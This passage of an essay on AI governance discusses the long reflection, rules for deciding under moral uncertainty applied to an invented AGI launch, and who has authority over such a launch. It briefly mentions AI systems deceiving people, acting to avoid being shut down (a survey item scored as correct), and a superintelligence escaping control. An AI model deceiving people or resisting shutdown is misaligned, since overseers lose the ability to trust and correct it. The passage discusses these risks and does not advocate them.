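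A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, pointed out that if value depends on very many factors, fixing one hardly helps, because the others will still ruin the result. MacAskill replied that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five, and that people could also try to improve many factors together. In the table, raising one of five factors from 0.8 to 1 adds about 0.08, while raising one of a hundred adds almost nothing.

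Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument, which doesn't rely on multiplying factors. They estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Other moral views put an upper limit on value, which makes scale matter less. But if such a view totals good and bad things separately, even one part in 10<sup>22</sup> devoted to something bad could keep the future below half its potential. Small flaws matter less if the bad is subtracted from the good before the limit is applied, but they object that a tiny change in the balance could then turn a future no better than extinction into a near-ideal one.

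Most people would prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but conclude that it is mistaken. They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't imply that anyone may take it on other people's behalf. A reader could reasonably trust the intuition more than any of these theories of value, and would then have less reason to hold out for the best possible future. They would still have good reason to avoid irreversible choices, because common-sense utopia isn't guaranteed either.

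### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Time to reflect is more useful if it brings people's views closer together. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unlikely that most people with power would eventually reach the right moral view and want to act on it, even under good conditions.

People already agree about a lot, but much of that agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. Some of it also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but may be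 far apart after 100 miles.

The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery may not show that people are moving towards the truth, because people with modern values would naturally see the history that produced those values as progress either way. The trend might also be an accident of which countries industrialised first or won wars, or an effect of economies that need educated workers, a need AGI could remove. Even if the progress is real, it might not extend to animals or digital minds. Many groups won it by campaigning for themselves, but animals such as chickens can't campaign, and people might design digital minds that never complain.

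Whether further reflection would produce agreement depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, careful thinkers from different cultures, and perhaps even aliens, have something to converge on. But the truth might be strange and demanding, so people could discover it and still not follow it, just as many people accept that they should give more to charity but don't. Some philosophers think moral beliefs always motivate, in which case people might avoid learning a truth that would demand too much of them. Others think a person can sincerely believe something is wrong and not care.

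Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or want. On one common version, what is right for someone depends on what they would want after ideal reflection, so people who start with different wants could reflect perfectly and still disagree. Even two people who decided that only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. They would also have to settle how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions, and under anti-realism they would have no independent standard for choosing.

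Both theories therefore leave room for failure. If realism is true, people are more likely to come to share beliefs, but it is more doubtful that those beliefs will motivate them. Anti-realism makes it easier for people to act on their conclusions, because these come from their own wants, but harder for them to reach the same ones.

MacAskill suggested in 2018 that the long reflection could help to test moral realism. If well-informed people with plenty of time still disagreed, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. Agreement would be weaker evidence for realism if everyone had relied on similar AI advisers, because the advisers' shared training could explain it. Persistent disagreement would also be hard to interpret, since people might have resisted a truth they disliked.

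### Compromise and trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. People with different values can sometimes make a trade that each regards as an improvement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them better without giving up much, a minority who cared a great deal could pay the majority to do so.

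Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that both want every galaxy, but for incompatible purposes, have little to offer each other. Superintelligent advisers could help people find good bargains and make unbreakable contracts, but they could also make threats more credible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

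Compromise also requires many groups to have something to bargain with. If a handful of people controlled everything, the best moral view might have no one to represent it. And a majority could ban things that only a minority values. After weighing these arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of its potential, up from less than 1 per cent in *What We Owe the Future*. The change shows both how speculative the estimate is and how much Forethought's hopes depend on power staying dispersed.

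Someone who expects neither agreement nor compromise might decide to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond with the example of a person who holds a billionth of the world's power. Even after a hundredfold increase, that person would control only a ten-millionth of the total. They could probably do more good in a world where people do tend to agree, so they should act as if they live in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously. This exception is a serious weakness, because it might apply to the head of a company close to superintelligence.

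### Whether safety can come first

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker argues that people can't make the world safe without first deciding the questions they mean to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People might also need to enhance their own minds before they could reflect well. But the long reflection is meant to consider how the world should be governed and whether people should alter human nature, which are among its largest questions.

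People would also have reasons to abandon the reflection. The first group to leave for the stars might gain enormously, and the more everyone expects someone to leave, the less reason anyone has to wait. Rival countries face the same coordination problem, but this one would last for 10,000 years, or about 500 generations. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent a breakout. He also doubts that so many generations would give up their own interests for people so distant from them.

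According to the EA Forum, critics think the trade-offs between safety and open options never disappear, so it makes little sense to treat them as separate stages. This objection is strong against a plan that requires complete safety first and free choice afterwards, but weaker if the aim is to keep the most important options open. A treaty on nuclear weapons restricts governments, but later governments can change it, whereas a genetic alteration that spread to everyone might be permanent. People can therefore prefer the more reversible way of reducing each risk. Viatopia can accommodate these trade-offs because it doesn't require people to finish one task before starting the other.

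In a 2021 blog post titled *"Long reflection" is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson worries that the plan would need a single world authority and would lead to stagnation. Banning only a few irreversible acts would take much less power than managing all research, but somebody would still have to enforce the ban against everyone for centuries. Officials with that power might never agree that the reflection was over.

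Stagnation might also make people worse at reflecting. Engineers and traders learn from their mistakes because bridges collapse and customers leave. In a society without such tests, ideas could spread because they flatter people or help them win allies. If the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people might use moral arguments to fight for a larger share.

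The long reflection need not halt growth, although a ban on leaving the solar system would eventually limit it. Success in competition is also poor evidence of good ethics, since slave-owning societies won wars and grew rich. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests a better test, letting people migrate and seeing which societies they choose. But he also considers capping each country's population so that none can dominate the others. That cap could close the most attractive countries to newcomers, and migration would then not reliably show which societies people prefer.

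People sometimes argue that preventing extinction keeps every option open, because wiser descendants can then decide what to do. Lukas Gloor, in a passage that MichaelA reproduces, objects that a future run by careful, compassionate thinkers is the one that least needs protecting. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become uncontrollable before such people are in charge. If he is right, safeguarding the ability to reflect requires much more than keeping humanity alive.

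### Whether people can reflect well enough

"Reflection" may be too vague to serve as a plan. People broadly agree on how to check a fact or find a contradiction, but not on how to decide whether happiness matters. The order in which someone reads Western and Eastern philosophy could change what they conclude, because each book affects how they understand the next.

A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) compares ethical reflection to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Someone could search honestly for a century and miss some factors, or a hypnotist could convince them that the answer is 2 × 2. Another commenter replies that a number has the same factors whatever anyone does, whereas ethics may have no answer apart from the process of reflection. Even so, people can rule out some processes. Almost nobody would accept conclusions they reached under hypnosis or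 in a cult, and a society can protect dissent without first defining ideal reflection.

Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for many years, thinks the main obstacle is that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, rather than that they lack time. In his view, they compete for status while claiming to pursue the good, and flattery or a plausible argument easily misleads them. He cites FTX, whose founder was trying to do as much good as possible, as an example of misplaced confidence. He concludes that humans can't safely build or oversee powerful AI, and that making it obey them wouldn't be enough. Dai wants a "long self-correction" in which people first try to fix these flaws, though he admits it may fail.

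Ord replied that he agrees with so much of this that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He uses "the long reflection" to mean continuing the messy process through which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He is wary of formalising it, because a formal process could get stuck. He also said that he isn't sure how to make clear sense of the claim that humans are bad at philosophy.

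Ord and Dai still differ about whether security or reflection should come first. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts existential security first. Dai thinks that people can't be secure until they have largely corrected themselves, because they could talk themselves into a permanent mistake or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. His order would be much worse for people alive today, who would have to wait for a process that might take longer than their lives, whereas MacAskill's version would let them benefit from AGI while the debate continues. If Dai is right about overconfidence, it would also be hard to know when the process is finished, since people who overrate their own wisdom may wrongly believe they have corrected themselves.

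### Reflection as ordinary politics

As Ord now describes it, the long reflection is close to something people already do. On one view, deliberating about how to live together is ordinary constitutional politics, which humanity has never stopped doing. AI makes it urgent to renegotiate the rules, because leaving them unchanged while everything around them changes would also be a radical choice. The immediate task is to get through this period of change still able to deliberate. Later generations could then agree on limits that rule out atrocities and keep arguing within them. The debate would not need a final answer, because a good society would be one that could continue it.

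This avoids some of the strangest features of the long reflection, because it doesn't require suspending history for 10,000 years or expecting ten billion people to agree. A society can also protect some rules and still let people change them, as constitutions do when they require, for instance, a larger majority or a second vote after an election.

Constitutional politics works partly because rulers need other people. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can resign. AGI could do all of their jobs, so a government that controlled it might be able to ignore them. The right to amend a constitution would then be of little use to people who could not make the government obey it. To keep the future open, people therefore need a secure way to make the government obey the constitution before those jobs are handed to machines.

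## Deciding when moral theories disagree

A constitution can keep a question open for generations, but a company deciding whether to launch a system may have only months. Its leaders could agree about every fact and still be unsure whose losses count. The case for launching soon to save lives relies on a person-affecting theory, while the case for a long delay relies mostly on an impersonal one. Jonas's objection to staking other people's lives rests partly on consent.

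Philosophers have proposed several rules for someone who has to choose without knowing which moral theory is right. In an invented example, a developer can launch an AGI now, delay it for some years of safety research, or never launch it. The table gives her credence in each theory, which is how likely she thinks the theory is to be correct, and a score for each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

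| Theory | Credence | Launch now | Delay | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Impersonal | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Consent-based | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

On the person-affecting theory, launching now is best because people alive today have the most to gain from it. On the impersonal theory, delay is best because it protects future generations. Never launching also protects them for a time, but it gives up the benefits. On the consent-based theory, it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. Never launching imposes no such risk, and delaying leaves time to ask for their consent.

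### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Under this rule, the developer would launch now and wouldn't have to compare the theories' scores.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the answer depends on how people divide up theories. Suppose the developer notices that her person-affecting theory is two theories, one that values all future years equally and one that discounts later years, and she gives each a credence of 0.25. Both still favour launching now. But the impersonal theory, at 0.3, becomes the one with the highest credence, so the rule switches to delay, although she is as confident as before that launching is right.

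Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have tried to repair the rule by treating two theories as one if a person is certain that they will never imply different choices. Most variants of a theory differ in some cases, so this leaves people with a tiny credence in each. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different theories that favour the worse-off. All 98 imply the same choice in the decision at hand, but under the repaired rule this person follows utilitarianism.

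Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem. The developer would still launch, since she thinks launching has a 50 per cent chance of being best. But this version ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though it is certain not to be the right one.

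### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. The developer multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the highest total:

- Launch now: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- Delay: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76
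- Never launch: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.29

She should therefore delay, although the theory she finds most likely favours launching. If her credence in that theory is *p*, and her credences in the other two stay in the ratio 3 to 2, launching scores *p* and delay scores 0.6*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*). Launching scores higher only if *p* is above 0.92/1.32, or about 70 per cent.

The main argument for this rule is that people already treat uncertainty about facts the same way. An engineer who thinks a bridge is probably sound still closes it if the chance of collapse is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

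Harman (2015) rejects the comparison in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*. She argues that people should do what is morally required however unsure they are, because otherwise holding a false moral view would excuse those who act on it. She may be right about blame, but her principle is little help to a developer who doesn't know what is required. MacAskill and colleagues instead ask what a rational and conscientious person with the developer's beliefs would prefer.

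### Theories without a common scale

The calculation assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another, but nothing in the theories guarantees this. A theory can rank the options and show that one gap between them is twice as large as another, but multiplying all its scores by 100 would leave the ranking and the proportions the same.

The choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose the developer assumes that saving one living person has the same value under the person-affecting and impersonal theories. If 100 people will live in the future for every person alive today, roughly 100 times as much is at stake under the impersonal theory, so she might multiply its scores by 100. The table shows the effect of this and two other changes of scale, with her credences unchanged.

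| Change of scale | Launch now | Delay | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Person-affecting scores × 3 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| Impersonal scores × 100 | 0.50 | 30.46 | 9.20 |
| Consent-based scores × 20 | 0.50 | 3.80 | 4.09 |

Each of the three options comes out best in at least one row. Launching ranks above delay once the person-affecting scores are multiplied by more than 2.3, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that 2.3 is too high.

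Putting two moral theories on a common scale by matching them in a case where they seem to agree doesn't always help. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the greatest happiness per person. The two theories coincide in a world with one inhabitant, but if we set the scale there, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism on almost every question about a population of billions. If we set it in a world with vastly more people than ours, average utilitarianism outweighs total utilitarianism on those questions instead.

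MacAskill and colleagues think people can often make meaningful comparisons between theories. Where they can't, one option is to normalise the scores, which means stretching or shrinking them so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed using one score for every theory's best option and another for every theory's worst. The invented scores already follow this rule, since each row runs from 0 to 1.

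Lockhart's rule has the odd consequence that removing an option that was never going to win can change how the others compare. Suppose the developer learns that never launching isn't possible. With two options left, each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so launching and delay both get 0.5, even though delay had been well ahead when there were three options.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give each theory's scores the same variance, which measures how widely they spread around their average. In the example the spreads are already similar, so delay still wins. But removing the third option would again produce a tie unless the developer set the scale using a wider range of decisions than this one.

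For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each alternative it beats, so with three options, first place earns two points and second place earns one. When each theory's points are weighted by credence in that theory, delay gets 1.3 points, launching 1.0 and never launching 0.7. Multiplying a theory's scores doesn't change this result, but neither does a real difference in how much is at stake. If the impersonal theory is right that extinction is 100 times as bad as the loss to people now alive, treating the theories' stakes as equal ignores the most important fact about the decision.

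### When a small credence decides everything

After the impersonal scores are multiplied by 100, launching wins only if the developer's credence in the person-affecting theory is above 99.3 per cent. A credence of about 0.4 per cent in the impersonal theory would then be enough to stop the launch. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A theory with so much at stake arguably ought to have a large influence when the developer's credence in it is 30 per cent, as it was originally, but if she let it decide at 0.4 per cent, she would be ignoring the theory she is almost certain is true.

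Absolute prohibitions make the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who can save ten lives by telling a lie and is 99 per cent sure that he should. If he has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. By the same reasoning, a developer with any credence in an absolute ban on imposing deadly risks could never launch anything. But she should also have some credence in an absolute duty to rescue the dying, which would make refusing to launch infinitely wrong too and leave the calculation without an answer.

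Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven could dominate every choice, and that the difficulty is therefore no special reason to ignore moral uncertainty. The reply is correct, but it leaves the developer without a usable rule.

A cap on how much any theory can have at stake would reduce the influence of high-stakes theories. If she multiplied the impersonal scores by no more than 10, launching would win above 94 per cent credence instead of 99.3. But she would have to justify the cap, and a limit on total value has strange effects. The importance of preventing extinction could depend on how many good lives people had already lived, since those lives would count towards the limit.

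### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, limit a theory's influence by giving it a fixed number of votes. They ask people to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The developer's parliament would have 50 person-affecting delegates, 30 impersonal and 20 consent-based.

The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a group with most of the seats a reason to make concessions, because every vote against it raises the chance that it loses. The developer then chooses the option with the most votes, so she never has to act on one with less support.

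If all the delegates voted for their first choices, the chances would be 50 per cent for launching, 30 for delay and 20 for never launching. The person-affecting delegates would value that lottery at 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.68, so they would refuse a guaranteed delay, which they value at only 0.6. They could accept a partial deal in which all 20 consent-based delegates and 10 person-affecting delegates switch to delay. This would raise every group's expected score.

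| Delegates | Lottery without a deal | Lottery with the deal | Delay for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Impersonal | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Consent-based | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Delaying now has 60 votes and launching has 40, so the developer delays. Multiplying the impersonal theory's scores by 100 doesn't change the result, because that theory still has 30 delegates and each group compares outcomes only on its own scale.

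The person-affecting delegates expected 0.76 but got 0.60, because nobody held the lottery. That is less than they would have expected without a deal. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real politicians would notice the deception, and stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't. This makes the method workable, but the result looks less like a fair compromise when the largest group would have rejected it had they known how the developer would decide.

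A parliament can also be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the developer convened a separate parliament for each training run, it might choose a series of runs that every theory ranks below some other series. The delegates couldn't concede a run that mattered little to them in return for getting their way on a later one that mattered more. Considering every future decision at once would solve this, but nobody could work out the answer. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that suggests some such flaw is unavoidable, since a rule that isn't reckless about tiny chances of enormous value must be either too timid or inconsistent.

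Other versions drop the voting. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to their credence in it and lets the theories' representatives trade. This suits a research budget better than a launch, which can't be divided. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, they left open whether bargaining is better than expected choiceworthiness with normalised scores.

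Bostrom (2009) introduced the parliament as a metaphor that he didn't think was literally correct. He has since said that his person-affecting analysis of when to launch superintelligence might serve as a caucus in a moral parliament. On that reading, "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is one caucus's opening position. The caucus would have to reach a deal with other delegates, including those who speak for future generations, before that position became advice.

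### Terms that others can accept

All these rules help one person act on her own mixture of beliefs, but a law also applies to people who don't share them. The tradition of public reason, whose best-known defender is John Rawls, holds that a government should look for terms that others can accept, even if another policy has a higher weighted score.

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, state the principle that governments may not enforce laws they can't justify to every reasonable person. Rawls required such justification only for basic justice and constitutional essentials, though he thought it usually desirable elsewhere. Many versions set a low standard, which a law meets if everyone can live with it or thinks it better than having no law.

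Suppose the three theories in the example belong to three groups of reasonable citizens, and each group accepts any option that scores at least 0.5 on its theory. Only delay is acceptable to all three groups. This would still be true if 90 per cent of citizens held the person-affecting theory. Treating those shares as credences would instead favour launching, which would score 0.90 against 0.63 for delay. Under the acceptability rule, a minority of any size can therefore block a policy it strongly objects to.

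If the groups insisted on 0.7, nothing would pass, so the government could not impose a delay and companies would remain free to launch. Two of the three groups consider that the worst outcome. Barrett and Schmidt defend this bias against legislation partly by arguing that many plausible moral theories require a special justification for coercion, while none treats a failure to coerce as wrong in itself. The argument is weaker for AGI, because a company that launches a deadly system also imposes something on people who never agreed to it.

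They conclude that moral uncertainty supports public justification as a weighty principle, but one that governments may override when enough is at stake. Extinction would surely qualify. A government that used this exception would again have to weigh moral theories against one another, and would face the same problems of scale.

### What a project could learn from the exercise

These methods are most useful for showing which assumption a decision depends on. In the example, reducing the person-affecting score for delay from 0.6 to 0.1 doesn't change the choice under expected choiceworthiness, but multiplying that theory's scores by 2.5 does. The developer's colleagues could argue for weeks about how much living people lose by waiting when they disagree mainly about how to compare those losses with everyone else's.

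The decisive assumption may also be factual. The example assumes that immediate launch is best for people alive today, but in Bostrom's timing model, delay is better for them if safety research is reducing the risk quickly enough. If the developer thought it was, both the person-affecting and impersonal theories would favour delay. All three rules would then agree, and she could spend her time checking how fast the research was reducing the risk.

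The numbers can look more exact than they are. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill reports a draft estimate that, under moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. A future with nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering is worth 5 at the lower weight and −1 at the higher one, so the estimate doesn't settle whether that future is better than nothing. MacAskill had already warned in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that philosophers were drawing practical lessons from moral uncertainty "too simplistically".

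None of the rules determines how much credence to give each theory. A developer who wants to launch can raise her credence in the person-affecting theory to 75 per cent, and no experiment will show that she is wrong. Publishing her credences would at least let others see what she had assumed.

It is also unclear whose credences an organisation should use. Barrett and Schmidt consider three options without choosing between them: the actual beliefs of one person, the range of beliefs it is rational to hold, and some combination of the beliefs of everyone in a society. If a company's leaders use their own credences, other people's moral views count only as far as the leaders find them plausible. Leaders with no credence in the consent-based theory would give no weight to the fact that billions of people had never agreed to the risk.

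## Who has the authority to decide

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver asks his passengers before he tries to jump an opening drawbridge. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. If the driver had jumped without asking, his passengers could complain even after a safe landing, because it was up to them whether to take the risk. Billions of people might have the same complaint against an AI company, even if its leaders had carefully weighed competing moral theories.

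### Consent and the veto

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains a treatment and its risks, and the patient may refuse it. Häggström doubts that this can work for engineering projects that affect everyone, and cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people. Even if only one person in a million objected to AGI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. If people don't have a veto, some of them have no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

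A patient who refuses surgery decides only for herself, but a person who vetoes AGI decides for everyone, including people who are dying now and might want to take Bostrom's gamble. They haven't consented to a delay either. One reply is that only the developer needs permission, because the developer is the one acting. That seems right for a company, which has no duty to rescue some strangers by endangering others. But it doesn't help a government that wants to ban AGI, because a ban is also imposed on people. Both building and banning AGI therefore need some kind of authority that doesn't require everyone's agreement.

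Häggström thinks companies need democratic consent even if nothing goes wrong, because success would still transform work and the rest of society. Getting that consent would take election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and in August 2025 he saw neither. In *Full speed ahead!*, he goes further and asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", which no existing election could supply.

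American voters have since started to pay attention. Just before the November 2026 congressional elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people who vote for a candidate are also voting on taxes and immigration, so the winner may not learn what they wanted done about AI. A referendum would let them vote on AI separately.

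Majority rule is also easier to accept when a later majority can reverse the decision. The losers of an election can hope to win the next one, but they couldn't vote out a superintelligence that had escaped control. Even a system people had deliberately put in charge could be hard to remove. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision and judge whether it worked. Because a launch would be so hard to undo, it should require a much larger majority than an ordinary law, as constitutional changes often do. A permanent ban should too, but a ban that lapsed after five years would need a smaller majority.

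### Developers, governments or the public

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know the systems. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei says that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. Someone who has trained many models has seen neat predictions fail, and a legislator can't pick up that experience from a briefing. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience shows that the dire predictions are mistaken, he owes everyone the reasoning. The demand is fair because outsiders can't check what Amodei knows unless he explains it, and his company benefits if they take his word for it.

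People who build these systems also disagree. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's alignment leads, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

Even if developers agreed about the risk, that wouldn't give them the right to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone should be in charge because they know more. An engineer can tell a family that their house has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing this year, but the family decides whether to stay. Likewise, a developer may be the best judge of how dangerous a model is without having any special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

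National governments can force companies to obey, and voters in a democracy can remove the government. Governments can also delegate decisions to experts without giving up control, as when they let a central bank set interest rates. Rost notes that this works because the legislature can monitor the bank and take the power back. Some legislators have already tried to make the decision about superintelligence themselves. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026, and legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in the United States.

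A national government answers only to its own citizens, but a system built in California could kill people in Kenya. Sobel's bill partly reflects this problem, since it would also require Britain to seek a worldwide ban. An international body would come closer to including everyone at risk, and it could restrain rivals who don't trust each other. But its members would be governments, many of them unelected. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu would count as much as India. If more powerful countries had more votes, a few states would decide for the rest. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first be run by a council of the United States and China, which together have only about a fifth of the world's people.

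Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a more direct public role through a "right to AI", under which communities would help set the aims of AI systems and the acceptable risks, for instance through local councils and public audits. They favour this partly because AI increasingly works as infrastructure and the public produced much of its training data. They also warn against "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to take part but give them no power. Local control suits decisions such as how a city uses AI in its welfare office, because other cities can choose differently, but one community's decision to launch a superintelligence would bind all the others.

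### Whether ordinary people can judge the risk

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy on grounds of public equality, which in Rost's summary means that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. A company might privately give a Peruvian farmer's life the same weight as its chief executive's life, but the farmer couldn't know this, whereas she can see that her vote counts the same as his. This argument doesn't depend on voters making better decisions than experts.

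Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues that a group whose members think in different ways can outperform individual experts, however able, when its members deliberate together. AI engineers tend to have similar training, so they may overlook the same things. A nurse might ask who would run a hospital if its systems had to be shut down, and a soldier might ask what a rival army would do in the week before a launch.

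Having more people decide can also help, under strict conditions. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person independently has a 55 per cent chance of finding it. A majority vote among 101 people will then be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a vote among 1,001 about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each person has only a 45 per cent chance, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. And if they all got their opinions from the same few videos, a thousand votes would carry little more information than a handful.

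Supporters of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, think voters often fail these conditions. Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. AI risk looks like a good example for him, since even specialists disagree about the probability of something that has never happened. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to such proposals on the grounds that nobody has ever identified a group with the knowledge and virtue needed to serve as guardians.

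A survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute suggests that it would be hard to choose the group that decides. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave 2,000 American adults a 16-point test on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers, so an electorate chosen by this test would be more cautious than the public. But 52 per cent of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, as did 46 per cent of those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, so an electorate chosen by occupation might be less cautious.

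The test isn't neutral either. The pollsters marked it correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so someone who had read a lot about AI's dangers would tend to score well. An epistocrat would have to decide what counts as knowledge before anyone voted, and that choice could determine the outcome of the vote.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Experts and the public could each decide a separate part of the question. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". Development would need approval from both scientists, who would judge whether the technology was safe, and the public, who would judge whether it was wanted.

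The signatories are unusually varied. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Statement's own page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while Rost gives more than 133,000. Neither total measures public opinion, because signatories choose themselves.

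Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collected the main criticisms in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump administration on AI, argued that only a global body with unchecked power could enforce the prohibition. He also didn't see how research could continue under a prohibition that lasted "until proven safe", and said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for a permanent ban. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

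Ball's worry about research is more serious. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn fastest from the finished system, a prohibition would keep them from the evidence they need to reach a consensus. Supporters of the Statement could reply that a system too dangerous to build is also too dangerous to build for study. But the prohibition would then last until someone could show in advance that the system was safe, as it would under Häggström's demand for proof.

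A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions. Probably few have, but people mostly adopted those technologies individually, and those who disliked them could go without them for years, which nobody could do with a superintelligence.

The Statement also doesn't specify which public has to buy in, how large a majority is enough or who measures support. A company could therefore try to meet the condition with an advertising campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, recalls people at OpenAI saying they needed "to sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it.

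### What people tell pollsters

In Hardin's press release, Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that his institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. The institute had commissioned the Bryson Gillette survey, which polled 2,000 adults, all in the United States, a country with about 4 per cent of the world's population.

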